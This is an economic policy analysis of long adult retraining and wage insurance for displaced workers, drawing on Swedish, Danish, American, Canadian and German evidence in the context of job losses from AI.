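A clerk who wants to become a nurse or an electrician has to study for a year or more, usually giving up most of her pay. Sweden has financed long adult study on a large scale twice since the 1990s, through the Knowledge Lift (1997–2002) and transition study support (since 2022). Long study can bring large benefits to people who would otherwise have little chance of working. There is much less evidence that it helps displaced office workers, and study grants often go to people who would have studied anyway.

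### When a year of study pays off

Economists often treat study as an investment. In the basic model, as Brandén (2022) explains in *Replacing student grants with loans*, people enrol if their future gains are worth more than the cost, with later gains counting for less. If study costs *C* in lost earnings and raises yearly pay for the next *n* years, the smallest raise that makes it worthwhile is:

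break-even raise = *C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value.

Suppose two Swedish clerks, aged 35 and 57, have lost their jobs. Each could take another job at SEK 360,000 a year until she retires at 67, or study full-time first. Tuition is free and the discount rate is 3 percent. After a year of study, the younger clerk has 31 working years left and the older one has nine. The table gives the extra yearly pay each would need to break even.

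| Situation | Clerk aged 35 | Clerk aged 57 |
|---|---|---|
| One year of study | SEK 18,000 (5%) | SEK 46,200 (13%) |
| Two years of study | SEK 37,300 (10%) | SEK 104,100 (29%) |
| One year, but she would otherwise have been out of work for half of it | SEK 9,000 (2.5%) | SEK 23,100 (6%) |
| One year, but the higher pay lasts only five years | SEK 78,600 (22%) | SEK 78,600 (22%) |

The older clerk needs a much larger raise because she has fewer years to earn it. A two-year course would have to raise her pay by 29 percent, which few courses could do. Both clerks would give up less pay by studying during a downturn, when jobs are scarce.

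AI could shorten the period over which a new skill pays off. If AI took over the new work after five years, the younger clerk would need more than four times the original raise to recover the cost of retraining, and her age would no longer be an advantage.

The table leaves out taxes, benefits and grants, which mainly affect who bears the cost. Its figures are therefore closer to the country's return than to the student's.

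### The Knowledge Lift

The Knowledge Lift aimed to bring adults with little schooling up to a three-year upper secondary level. *The aggregate labor market effects of the Swedish knowledge lift program* (Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman, 2008) describes it as the largest programme of its kind anywhere. More than 10 percent of the Swedish labour force took part between 1997 and 2000. About 220,000 people aged 25 to 55 were enrolled in the autumn of 1997, many of them part-time.

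Municipalities ran the programme through Komvux, their existing adult education system. Participants chose what to study. Most courses taught general subjects such as Swedish, English and mathematics, but vocational courses were also available. People entitled to unemployment insurance could typically study for up to a year on a grant equal to their benefits. About 56,000 people had this grant in autumn 1997.

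Evidence on what participants gained is mixed. Stenberg and Westerlund, cited by Albrecht and colleagues, followed people until 2003 and found that the programme raised yearly earnings for those who stayed more than one semester. An earlier study by Albrecht and colleagues found no significant effect on wages, but it measured them in 2000, when many participants had only recently finished.

A programme this large could also change which jobs employers create. To estimate that effect, Albrecht and colleagues built a model in which employers choose whether to open jobs that require upper secondary education. They fitted it to Swedish data from 1996 and then moved 10 percent of the workers in the model from the less educated group to the more educated one.

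| Group in the model | Change in yearly income | Change in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person who gains the education alone | +SEK 23,000 | +2.6 points |
| People who gain it in a mass programme | +SEK 37,000 | +3.2 points |
| People who already had it | +SEK 13,000 | +0.6 points |
| People who remain less educated | −SEK 4,000 | −1.7 points |

Participants gain more in a mass programme because employers respond to the larger supply of educated workers. The share of vacancies that require upper secondary education rises from 14 to 25 percent. This also benefits people who already have that education, whereas job search programmes can harm others looking for the same jobs. People who remain less educated lose out because employers open fewer jobs for them.

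However, the model assumes that adults who complete the programme become as productive as people who already had the education. The latter may have earned more partly for other reasons, such as ability or family background. Even if the assumption holds, someone who gave up a full year's income to study would need about seven and a half years to recoup it from the gain in the table's first row.

Sweden's actual outcomes don't settle the question. The model predicted a small rise in unemployment, but unemployment fell from 7.7 percent in 1996 to 4.5 percent in 2003 as the economy recovered from a deep recession. The less educated share of the workforce shrank by about 6 percentage points, partly because better-educated young people replaced retiring workers.

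In a more cautious simulation, the programme added about SEK 9 billion a year to the economy. It cost SEK 21–27 billion in total, so it would have paid for itself in about three years. Albrecht and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, partly because the programme drew teachers away from ordinary schools.

The model's optimistic result depends on employers creating jobs for newly educated workers. Employers had reason to do this in the late 1990s because those workers were more productive. If AI could do much of the work people had trained for, employers would have less reason to create those jobs, and a mass programme could leave many graduates competing for few vacancies.

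### When Sweden replaced grants with loans

Having to borrow may affect whether adults study. From 2003 to 2006, Sweden offered a recruitment grant to adults aged 25 to 50 who had not finished upper secondary school and were unemployed or at risk of losing their jobs. Ordinary student aid combined a grant with a loan. The recruitment grant replaced the loan for up to 50 weeks, a change worth about SEK 14,500 a year to most students and SEK 30,500 to some who had previously earned more.

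A new government abolished the grant at the end of 2006. People who had received student aid in the previous five years had never qualified for it, so Brandén used them as a comparison group. Among people who would have qualified, enrolment in adult education fell by 1 percentage point, or about 10 percent, and the number of credits passed fell by 29 percent.

So about nine in ten people who studied under the old rules would probably have enrolled without the grant. But the larger drop in credits suggests that the grant also helped people study more or finish their courses. One reason could be that people dislike debt. In an experiment that Brandén cites, fewer people accepted a contract when it was called a loan than when the same financial terms were given another name.

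Brandén also reports that abolishing the grant increased unemployment by an average of 76 days per person over eight years and reduced total earnings by about SEK 12,000. The unemployment estimate is hard to believe, because only about one in ten eligible people enrolled in a given year. Even if abolition had affected all of them, each would have had to be unemployed for about 760 more days to produce that average. The two groups' job prospects probably diverged for other reasons too, so the results on enrolment are more reliable.

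Men earned about SEK 28,000 less over the eight years and women about SEK 13,000 more. In a Swedish summary, *Studiebidrag i stället för lån?* (2022), Brandén suggests that men and women differed in how readily they gave up work to study, and that their courses may have led to jobs with different pay. More women seem to have worked instead of studying once the grant was gone, which raised their earnings in the first few years.

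### Danes who retrained after an injury

The best results for long retraining come from Danes who could no longer do physical work. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) used register data to follow people who had worked steadily until an accident at work limited what they could earn. Some then took bachelor's degrees that built on their training and experience.

Injured people who choose to study may be more ambitious or less badly hurt than those who do not. To avoid this selection bias, the economists compared workers whose access to higher education differed under Danish admission rules. In an example from the newsletter plausiblyexog's post on the study (2023), a trained carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener with otherwise similar vocational training must first spend three more years in high school.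 If carpenters recover better than gardeners after similar injuries, access to higher education is a likely reason.

Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, where they earned 25 percent more than before their accidents. Without it, they ended up entirely on disability benefits. In the 2023 version of the study, Humlum, Munch and Plato estimated that public subsidies for this retraining paid for themselves four times over. They also concluded that too few injured workers retrained, especially in middle age.

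That conclusion is consistent with the break-even table, in which older people gain less from study, because an injured carpenter who would otherwise live on disability benefits gives up almost no earnings by studying. A displaced clerk can usually find some kind of job, so she gives up more and has less to gain. The Danish results therefore probably overstate how much a degree would help her, unless she would otherwise spend years without work.

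The degrees in *Changing Tracks* led to cognitive occupations, which people with a back injury can still do but AI might replace. Graduates could still have an advantage over other office workers if employers value their practical experience. For example, a construction architect who used to be a carpenter knows how a building goes together and can probably spot a mistake in an AI-generated plan that someone without that experience would miss.

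A claims handler would need to move the other way, out of purely cognitive work. Nursing and the trades use little of her insurance knowledge, and she may not qualify for direct entry to the courses. The Danish study is good evidence that adults can manage demanding retraining, but it did not test moves out of cognitive work.

### How Sweden's transition study support works

Sweden's transition study support (*omställningsstudiestöd*) is aimed at people with established careers. The government introduced it in 2022 alongside looser dismissal rules. The Swedish Board of Student Finance (CSN) describes the terms in *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025).

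Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months, averaging at least 16 hours a week. The course must strengthen their future position in the labour market. They can keep their job but must take time off to study. The support covers up to 44 weeks of full-time study.

The state grant replaces 80 percent of previous pay, up to about SEK 24,200 a month in 2025. *24 000 kronor för att byta yrke* (Habbe 2026) reports a maximum of nearly SEK 24,000 for four weeks of study in 2027. Students can also borrow, and many collective agreements add a grant for people who earn above the ceiling. In a 2024 comparison by Fredriksson and Seim, the grant in ordinary student aid was just under SEK 4,000 a month.

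Such generous support makes study much more worthwhile for the student than for the country. With 80 percent of her pay covered, the 57-year-old clerk gives up about SEK 72,000 for a year of study. She breaks even if her pay then rises by SEK 9,200 a year, but for the country to break even, her output has to rise by about SEK 46,200 a year. Students therefore have less reason to check whether a course is worthwhile, so the state has to do it.

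The rules on course length poorly suit office workers who need a new profession. People under 40 can't get the support for a course of more than 80 weeks, such as a three-year nursing degree. Older people can take longer courses, but the support covers only the first 44 weeks. A 35-year-old clerk therefore can't use it to train as a nurse, even though she would have more years to benefit from the degree than an older student. She could still get ordinary student aid, but would have to rely much more on loans.

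### Who applied and who received support

By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied. CSN had decided on 61,700 of them and approved 23 percent. It paid SEK 577 million to about 5,200 people in 2023 and SEK 1.2 billion to 12,400 people in 2024. According to SNS, the government had set aside SEK 2.84 billion for 2024.

Slow processing was a major cause of the underspending. In an answer to parliament, Sweden's education ministry blamed the slow processing on complicated rules, a short time to prepare and high initial demand. *Längtan efter livslångt lärande* (2023), by the transition council Omställningsfonden, reports that more than 47,000 people applied in the first year. There was money for nearly 9,000 of them, but CSN did not have the staff to process all the applications.

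Many people had to decide whether to start a course before they knew if they would get the support. CSN examined a sample of refusals from the second application round, in spring and summer 2023. Of these applicants, 19 percent had already received other student aid and 16 percent had not registered for the course. Applicants aged 40 or over were more than twice as likely as younger ones not to have registered, perhaps because they could not afford to study without the grant.

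CSN's *Årsredovisning 2025* reports that waiting times have since fallen. But a second agency, Försäkringskassan, has to calculate each applicant's previous income, and it said in a later report that the agencies had found no further cost-effective way to speed up the process.

Kollega's *Fler får studiestöd för att skola om sig* (2026) reports that CSN approved 63 percent of applications in 2026, up from 15 percent in October 2022, but still expected to pay out only SEK 3.5 billion of the SEK 7.3 billion available. Martin Wästfelt, chief negotiator at the white-collar union Unionen, told the magazine that more people should use the support because of AI, but that universities offer too few courses suited to people with jobs.

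In the first two application rounds for Sweden's transition study support, people in the occupations most at risk from AI were less likely to apply than people in those least at risk. *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?* (Fredriksson and Seim, 2024), which covers 30- to 55-year-olds, puts the difference at 0.7 percentage points. That is very large, given that only about 0.4 percent of those who met the study's criteria applied. But the study's measure of AI risk is based on patents and dates from 2018, so it may be a poor guide to which jobs generative AI affects.

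Workers with a higher personal risk of unemployment were slightly more likely to apply but less likely to succeed. When the estimated risk was 5 percentage points higher, the approval rate was 12 points lower. Fredriksson and Seim identify two likely causes:

- **Order of application:** CSN dealt with applications in the order they arrived. In the second round, people who applied as soon as it opened had about a year more education than those who applied a month later.
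- **Opinions from transition councils:** An application with an opinion from a council was about 69 percentage points more likely to succeed. People at high risk of unemployment were less likely to have one.

Retraining in the United States reaches a different group. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports that, in the main federal programme, participants who receive training are more likely than the others to have no more than a high school education. But the vast majority of participants get no formal training, only lighter help such as careers advice.

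### Would they have studied anyway?

Fredriksson and Seim concluded that the support mainly paid for studies that would have gone ahead without it. They compared applicants whom CSN approved with those it refused. The two groups had similar earnings before they applied. When courses began, the share with any earnings fell by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that the refused applicants started studying too.

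The slow decisions weaken this comparison. Anyone refused because she had already started a course on ordinary student aid was studying without the new support. And if no applicants knew the outcome before their course began, the decision could hardly affect who enrolled. The same grant might persuade more people to study if they heard in time. Refused applicants who never registered for their courses would make the two groups' earnings differ more, but earnings still fell by similar amounts in both.

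CSN asked people who received the support in 2023 whether they would have studied without it, and 33 percent said they would not or probably would not. About half would have used ordinary student aid instead, and the rest would have financed their studies themselves. The share who would not otherwise have studied was 45 percent among people who had not received student aid in the previous term and 14 percent among those who had.

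These answers may be too favourable to the scheme, since people who receive a generous grant have some reason to say they needed it. But the first year was unusual because people already studying could apply. As fewer recipients come from that group, the share who start studying because of the grant may rise.

If CSN's figure of 33 percent is right, the cost per additional student is high. CSN paid an average of about SEK 96,000 in grants per recipient in 2023. If two out of three recipients would have studied anyway, each additional student cost about SEK 290,000, before subtracting what the state saved on ordinary student aid.

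Fredriksson and Seim suggest offering larger student loans to older people, or limiting the grant to people who have received notice. The second option would direct more money to displaced workers, but it would exclude a claims handler who sees that her occupation has stopped hiring and wants to leave before she loses her job. They also propose that CSN give priority to applicants at high risk of unemployment, which would require a measure of risk that is updated as AI advances.

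### What happened after the courses

The effect of transition study support on employment and pay is still unknown. CSN found that nearly all recipients who had finished their studies were in work, although slightly more were unemployed than before. Just over half of those who had definitely finished had moved to a different industry. Their real pay was 6.3 percent lower than before they studied, but inflation had cut real pay slightly more for Swedish employees as a whole.

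CSN considers it too early to judge the effect on pay, because few people had finished and the follow-up was short. The follow-up also had no comparison group, and people who changed industry may already have planned to do so. The clearest positive result is that university students on the support passed about 90 percent of the credits they took, compared with 87 percent for students of similar age on ordinary aid. This is encouraging because many had been out of education for years, but passing a course does not guarantee a better job.

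### When skills change during the course

Choosing a long course means predicting what employers will want when it ends. AI is improving so quickly that a prediction that was reasonable at the start of a two-year course could be badly wrong by the end. A short course is less risky because the student finishes sooner and gives up less pay.

Official approval offers only limited protection against choosing the wrong field. CSN approved a larger share of applications for specific programmes, including business administration and information technology, than for separate courses. CSN suggests that applicants for specific programmes could justify their choice more easily. Business administration and IT both include a lot of work that AI can now do, and many Swedish IT graduates already have to work outside their field. Transition councils assess whether a course matches labour market needs, but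 today's vacancies are a poor guide to demand after graduation.

Suppose the 35-year-old clerk spends two years training as an accountant. If accountants' work lasts until she retires, she needs a raise of about 10 percent to break even. If AI takes over most of that work five years after she graduates, she needs a raise of about 44 percent. If employers stop hiring junior accountants before she graduates, she may get no raise.

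Nursing and teaching look safer, because Renault's analysis of Danish jobs found that AI was more likely to assist health professionals and teachers than to replace them. Skilled trades also involve physical work that current AI mostly can't do. Training for these jobs takes longer than a course in office software, but the higher pay or steady work is likely to last longer. Not every clerk would want such a job or be good at it, and if many clerks retrained for the same trade, they would eventually compete with one another.

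Dividing a long course into stages would reduce the risk. If demand fell, a clerk who had earned a recognised qualification after the first year could take a job or change direction without losing all the benefit of her training. The Danish results for injured workers also suggest letting people build on earlier training, which shortens the course and lets them keep using some of their experience.

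Long retraining could be worthwhile even if AI advances quickly, provided people can move into work that AI is unlikely to take over. It is much riskier for people moving from one exposed office occupation to another. This judgement rests on evidence from other groups, because nobody appears to have followed Danish or Swedish office workers displaced by AI through a course of a year or more. The 57-year-old clerk has a harder choice, since few long courses would raise her pay enough in the nine years or less she has left to work. She may do better to take a job soon, even if it pays less than the one she lost.

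## Wage insurance

Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Without it, a 57-year-old clerk who takes such a job soon after losing her old one avoids a long search but bears the whole pay cut herself. Neither Denmark nor Sweden has a general public scheme, so the evidence comes from the United States, Canada and Germany and may not apply there. The American scheme seems to have brought people back to work sooner and paid for itself, but the Canadian and German schemes had little effect.

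### How the payment changes a job search

Most schemes use some version of this formula:

monthly payment = min(*s* × (*w*₀ − *w*), *c*)

Here *w*₀ is pay in the old job, *w* is pay in the new one, *s* is the share of the gap that the scheme covers and *c* is the maximum payment. Anyone whose new job pays at least as much as the old one gets nothing.

Suppose the Copenhagen claims handler earned DKK 40,000 a month, and an invented Danish scheme covers half of any pay cut for two years, up to DKK 5,000 a month:

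| New monthly pay | Pay cut | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKK 36,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 38,000 |
| DKK 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| DKK 28,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 (ceiling) | 33,000 |

A payroll department offers her DKK 32,000 a month. If she accepts, she earns DKK 768,000 over two years, or DKK 864,000 with wage insurance. If she turns it down, she gets about DKK 22,000 a month in benefits until she finds a claims job at her old salary. Before tax and over those two years, waiting gives her more money only if she finds that job within about 10.7 months, or about 5.3 months with wage insurance.

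Wage insurance changes which choice is better for her only if her monthly chance of getting a claims job is between roughly 8 and 19 percent. That chance depends on how many insurers are hiring. In the earlier example, ten applications a month gave her a 26 percent chance while insurers were hiring normally. She would wait less than four months on average, so she should hold out with or without wage insurance. After insurers stopped hiring, her chance fell to 3 percent. If she held out then, she could expect to spend about 17 of the 24 months unemployed, so she should take the payroll job in either case.

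People rarely know their chances this precisely. A claims handler who wrongly expects insurers to start hiring again may wait too long, and wage insurance gives her a reason to stop waiting. It also makes each job offer worth more, so she has more reason to search. But if her old occupation has clearly disappeared, the payment mostly compensates her for a pay cut she would have had to accept anyway.

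### The American scheme for workers over 50

The American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that ran until 2022 for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. The programme mainly offered training and longer unemployment benefits. From 2009, people who were at least 50 when they found a new job could get wage insurance instead, which paid them half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. For most of the period studied, each person could receive at most $10,000 in total, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year could not claim.

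In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The younger ones became eligible for wage insurance at 50 if they were still out of work, so the economists left out most of those who turned 50 soon after the layoff.

American disability benefits complicate the comparison, because people can get them more easily from the age of 50, and some then stop working. Hyman and colleagues therefore also studied people whose layoffs the government had judged not to be due to trade. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. The two groups together included 76,500 workers.

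Two years after the layoff, employment among people covered by the trade programme was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. Among people not covered, it was 7.7 points lower. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of eligibility for wage insurance.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of eligibility |
|---|---|
| Employment during the first two years | +8 to 17 points |
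| Employment after four years | Close to zero |
| First period out of work | About 3 months shorter, from an average of 18 months |
| Total earnings over four years | +$18,260, or 27% |

The earnings figure excludes the insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work. Pay in the first new job was no lower for eligible people, although wage insurance should make people more willing to accept low pay. Hyman and colleagues think this is because job offers tend to get worse the longer someone is unemployed. People who found work sooner avoided some of that decline, which may have offset their willingness to accept less.

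Wage insurance had no measurable effect on whether people changed industry, although supporters had hoped it would help them move into growing ones. About 69 percent of people just too young to qualify had changed industry after four years, and eligible people were no more likely to have done so.

The economists estimate that the government saved about $10,800 per eligible worker through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. It spent about $3,000 on payments and $150 on administration. Even without the correction for disability benefits, the savings exceeded the costs.

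### How far to trust the American result

Almost half of the 16.5-point employment estimate comes from the drop among people who could not get wage insurance. If disability benefits lowered employment more in that group than among people covered by the trade programme, the estimate is too high. It is reassuring that employment also fell in the covered group at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but access to wage insurance does not change.

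Such a large effect is harder to explain given how few people received payments. About half of eligible workers used any service from the trade programme, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them got wage insurance. That is no more than about one in eight eligible people, although the share was presumably higher in the main sample, which covered firms where Hyman and colleagues expected many claims. Eligibility can also help people who never receive a payment, because they may search harder and find a job that pays as well as the old one. But many people would have had to respond this way for employment to rise by 17 points.

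The economists' model of job search also predicts a smaller effect, with wage insurance shortening the time out of work by six to eight weeks, about half the measured reduction. This prediction is within the study's margin of error and seems a safer basis for planning.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, an earlier paper by some of the same economists (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found only small effects. It compared people aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49. Older people have more trouble finding work anyway, so this comparison probably understated the benefit.

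### The Canadian and German schemes

Canada tested wage insurance in the mid-1990s in the Earnings Supplement Project, a randomised trial in five cities (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*). The project enrolled 8,144 people who had permanently lost a job after at least three years. It offered half of them 75 percent of any pay cut, up to CAD 250 a week, if they found a new full-time job within 26 weeks. Payments ended two years after the offer.

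The offer raised the share who found full-time work within those 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the offer, the group's average earnings were 4.6 percent lower than the control group's, perhaps because some people had accepted worse jobs. Time on unemployment benefits hardly changed, so the scheme cost the government CAD 1,340 per person over those 15 months, before counting extra income tax.

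Workers in focus groups said the offer did not make them search harder or start sooner, but did lead them to consider entry-level jobs, including jobs in other fields. Considering such jobs would be useful for office workers whose occupation is shrinking, but focus group statements are weaker evidence than a record of the jobs people took.

Germany ran a national scheme, *Entgeltsicherung*, from 2003 to 2011 for unemployed people aged 50 and over. In its later years it covered half of the fall in take-home pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Few people used it. Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues (2006) report in *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“* that it supported about 6,400 new jobs in 2004, or 1 percent of the jobs that people aged 50 to 64 started that year. They compared people just over 50 with slightly younger people and could not show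 that the scheme had improved older people's chances of finding work. Because so few people took part, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit to those who did.

A later trial tested whether better information would help. In October 2011, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, sent brochures about the scheme to 2,600 randomly chosen men who could qualify. The results varied by age:

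- **50 to 54:** Slightly more men claimed wage insurance, but fewer found a job by the end of the year. The extra payments apparently went to men who would have found work anyway.
- **55 to 59:** More men claimed it, and the share who found a job by the end of 2012 rose by 4 percentage points.
- **60 to 64:** The brochure had no clear effect.

The gain among men aged 55 to 59 is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant when the researchers estimated the effect of knowing about the scheme rather than the effect of receiving the brochure. The scheme also closed three months after the brochures went out, so the men had little time to use what they had learned.

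### Why the results differ

Hyman and colleagues mainly blame the rules. Canadians had only 26 weeks to find a job, and Germans had to apply before they started one. In the American scheme, more than 40 percent of eligible people who found work took longer than 26 weeks. An earlier American pilot had a 26-week deadline, and few people received payments.

The deadline is probably not the whole explanation. The American scheme had its main effect in the first few months after people lost their jobs, when the Canadian offer was also still open. Another Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, required welfare recipients to find full-time work within a year, yet it raised employment and paid for itself.

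Low take-up does not explain the Canadian result well either. One in five Canadians who got the offer received payments, apparently a larger share than among eligible Americans. The Canadian trial was also large enough to detect an effect as big as the American one.

In Germany, Brussig and colleagues blamed low take-up on unclear rules, caseworkers who seldom promoted the scheme and workers who had not heard of it. But by 2012, about two-thirds of the men in the brochure trial's control group who answered its survey knew about the scheme, compared with 53 percent of eligible workers in an American survey. Lack of awareness probably mattered more in the early years.

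The American and Canadian results may differ partly because the workers differed. The American estimate applies to people around 50 who had lost their jobs to trade and would typically have been out of work for a long time. The Canadian trial was not limited to older workers, and many of its participants might have found jobs quickly without help. The American estimate may also be too high. Wage insurance with simple rules probably gets some older workers back to work sooner, but a government should not assume that it will pay for itself.

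### What Denmark and Sweden have instead

The closest public equivalent in both countries is unemployment benefits for people who can find only part-time work. They can often combine these benefits with their wages for a limited time. The benefits replace pay for missing hours, so they would not help the claims handler if she took a full-time payroll job at DKK 32,000, because she would no longer be unemployed.

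Benefits of this kind seem to work fairly well elsewhere. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a Swiss study by Gerfin and Lechner, which found that topping up the pay of unemployed people who took low-paid interim jobs was among the country's most effective programmes. In Finland, Kyyrä found that partial benefits may help people move on to full-time work.

In Sweden, unemployed people who take a job can later return to their unused benefits, and in Denmark they can extend their benefits by working. These rights make it less risky to accept lower pay, but they do not replace any of the lost pay. Swedish office workers have no general right to compensation for lower pay in a new full-time job, because it depends on what their collective agreement or transition council offers.

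Swedish unions and employers could add wage insurance to the support they already run. One reason private insurers do not sell it may be that people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it. Covering everyone under an agreement would avoid this problem. But like income insurance, it would be vulnerable if many members lost their jobs to AI at once.

A Danish or Swedish scheme would start from a different position than the American one:

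- **Time out of work:** Displaced Danes and Swedes usually find work sooner than the Americans in the study did, so there is less unemployment for wage insurance to prevent. Danish claimants already have to accept suitable job offers.
- **Benefits saved:** Danish benefits are generous, so the state saves more for each month of unemployment avoided. It would still recover the claims handler's DKK 96,000 from benefits alone only if she started work more than four months sooner.
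- **Size of pay cuts:** After past mass layoffs, displaced Danes and Swedes who found work had fairly small lasting pay cuts. Wage insurance would cost little if that continued, but it would not do much for most people either.

AI could make pay cuts larger by reducing the value of experience in many office occupations. Wage insurance would then protect incomes better than it would after an ordinary layoff, but only for people who found another job.

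### Professionals, younger workers and employers

The American limit of $50,000 on pay in the new job would exclude many displaced professionals. Someone whose salary fell from $110,000 to $60,000 would get no payment, despite losing almost half her salary.

A strict limit can also reward people for choosing a worse-paid job. Suppose an American who earned $70,000 a year has two offers. One pays $50,000, which comes to $110,000 over two years with the maximum $10,000 in wage insurance. The other pays $52,000, which is over the limit, so it comes to only $104,000. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that workers clustered just below the limit, perhaps because few knew the rules well enough.

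A Nordic scheme could cap the payment without limiting pay in the new job. In the hypothetical Danish scheme, a professional whose pay fell from DKK 60,000 to DKK 40,000 a month would get the maximum of DKK 5,000 a month. The payment would cover only a quarter of her loss, but the cap would make the cost to the state predictable.

The American results provide little evidence about younger workers. A 35-year-old has more time to build a career in a new industry, so she might use wage insurance to enter one. She might also take the money for a job she would have accepted anyway, as German men in their early fifties seem to have done. New graduates would get nothing, because they have no previous salary to compare with their new one.

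A large scheme could also lead employers to offer lower wages. Suppose the payroll department knows that the state will cover half of the claims handler's pay cut. If it offers her DKK 30,000 a month instead of DKK 32,000, she loses only DKK 1,000 of the difference while the insurance lasts, and the state pays the rest. American employers had little chance to do this, because the state paid workers directly and fewer than 0.3 percent of new benefit claimants were eligible. In a national scheme, every employer would know that most displaced applicants qualified.

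Collective agreements would limit such pay cuts in Denmark and Sweden, but less for office workers whose individual salaries are well above any agreed minimum. Germany required employers to pay the collectively agreed wage or, where there was none, at least the customary wage in the region. A similar rule would help, although officials would have to decide the customary wage for each job.

### Proposals for job losses caused by AI

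Anthropic (2026) included wage insurance in an economic policy framework for the United States in June. The government would pay a capped, temporary supplement to people who take lower-paid jobs after losing one. Anthropic acknowledges that the Canadian and German evidence is less encouraging. It recommends the measure when unemployment is about 5 percent and people move between jobs often. At about 10 percent unemployment, it relies more on longer unemployment benefits and direct support. Anthropic sells the technology that could cause the job losses, so it has an interest in policies that make them easier to accept. But changing the policy as unemployment rises makes sense, because wage insurance only helps people who have found another job.

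The economist Ioana Marinescu makes a similar distinction in *Resilient by Design*. Her "AI Adjustment Insurance" would combine wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. If AI caused high and lasting unemployment, support would shift towards a guaranteed income. According to Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job*, OpenAI has proposed wage insurance and cash payments that start automatically when job losses from AI reach a set level.

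Schemes reserved for people displaced by AI would need a way to identify them. In the American trade programme, investigators had to decide whether imports or something else, such as automation, had caused each layoff, and they approved only about 61 percent of applications. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help.

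Proving that AI caused a layoff could be harder still. An insurer might cut its claims department during a downturn, after buying AI software and losing customers, and its managers might not know how many of the job cuts were due to each cause. Danish and Swedish unemployment benefits do not depend on why an employer needed fewer staff. Wage insurance could likewise cover any displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job. More people would qualify, but the claims handler could accept the payroll job without waiting for an official to decide whether AI had replaced her.

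## How fast programmes can grow, and what that costs

Meetings and courses can help displaced workers only if there are enough caseworkers and course places when people need them. The best test of rapid expansion comes from Sweden in the early 1990s. Unemployment rose sharply, and the government expanded its programmes to a scale that no other OECD country matched. Most studies of the training from those years found little or no benefit.

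### Sweden's expansion in the 1990s

Sweden's unemployment rate, which excludes people in programmes, rose from 1.5 percent in 1990 to just over 8 percent in 1993 (Forslund and Krueger 2008, *Did Active Labour Market Policies Help Sweden Rebound from the Depression*). Including them, it rose from just under 3 percent to 13 percent. The share of the labour force in programmes therefore roughly tripled in three years, from about 1.5 to about 5 percent.

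In Sweden, training grew first, and the number of participants doubled in the second half of 1991. Work placements and subsidised jobs followed, many of them under new schemes. *Does active labour market policy work?* (Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström, 2002) reports that programmes cost more than 3 percent of GDP at their peak in 1994. OECD statistics give a lower average of 1.8 percent for 1991–95, which was still the highest of any member country.

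Even this expansion did not keep up with unemployment. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmes typically took in 40 to 50 percent of people without a regular job, but by 2000 the share was about 30 percent.

As in Denmark before 1994, people in Sweden could also renew their benefits by joining a programme. Benefits officially lasted 14 months for most workers, but five months in a programme counted as employment and started a new benefit period. Forslund and Krueger found that the average time people had been continuously registered with the employment service rose from about 400 days in 1994 to about 700 in 2000, partly because the register began only in 1991. People who had joined a programme had been through two or three on average, and one in ten had been through at least six.

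### What the evaluations found

Studies of Swedish training in the early 1980s mostly found that it raised employment or income. The studies of 1990s training that Calmfors and colleagues reviewed usually found no effect or a negative one. Selection bias was especially hard to avoid, because almost everyone who stayed unemployed eventually joined a programme, and those who never joined had often found work first.

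*An Evaluation of the Swedish System of Active Labour Market Programmes* (Sianesi, 2002) compared people who joined a programme in a given month with similar people who were still unemployed and had not yet joined. It followed 116,130 people who first became unemployed in 1994. Those who joined were at first up to 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a lock-in effect. Over five years they were on average about 5 points more likely to have one, but for up to three years they were also more likely to be drawing benefits.

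The estimated gain in employment is probably too large. Some people lost contact with the employment service, and a follow-up survey found that about half of them had found work without reporting it. Fewer participants than non-participants lost contact, so the estimate probably misses more jobs among non-participants. If half of the missing people in both groups had jobs, the estimated gain shrinks by more than half.

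In *Differential Effects of Swedish Active Labour Market Programmes for Unemployed Adults* (Sianesi 2001), subsidised jobs with ordinary employers did best by far, and programmes generally worked better the more they resembled regular work. But employers also used such schemes to replace regular staff. The statistical studies that Calmfors and colleagues reviewed typically found that 100 subsidised jobs removed 60 to 70 regular ones. Training did not appear to have this effect.

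Calmfors and colleagues conclude that the programmes probably lowered the official unemployment rate but also lowered regular employment. Forslund and Krueger think the programmes did very little to speed the recovery and mainly eased hardship for people who had lost their jobs. Unemployment started to fall four years later than a simple forecast based on earlier Swedish downturns had predicted.

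### Why the training disappointed

Forslund and Krueger offer three possible reasons for the poor results: courses got worse as their number grew, there were few vacancies to train people for, and many participants came mainly to renew their benefits. They know of no hard evidence that distinguishes between these explanations, but some individual studies contain clues.

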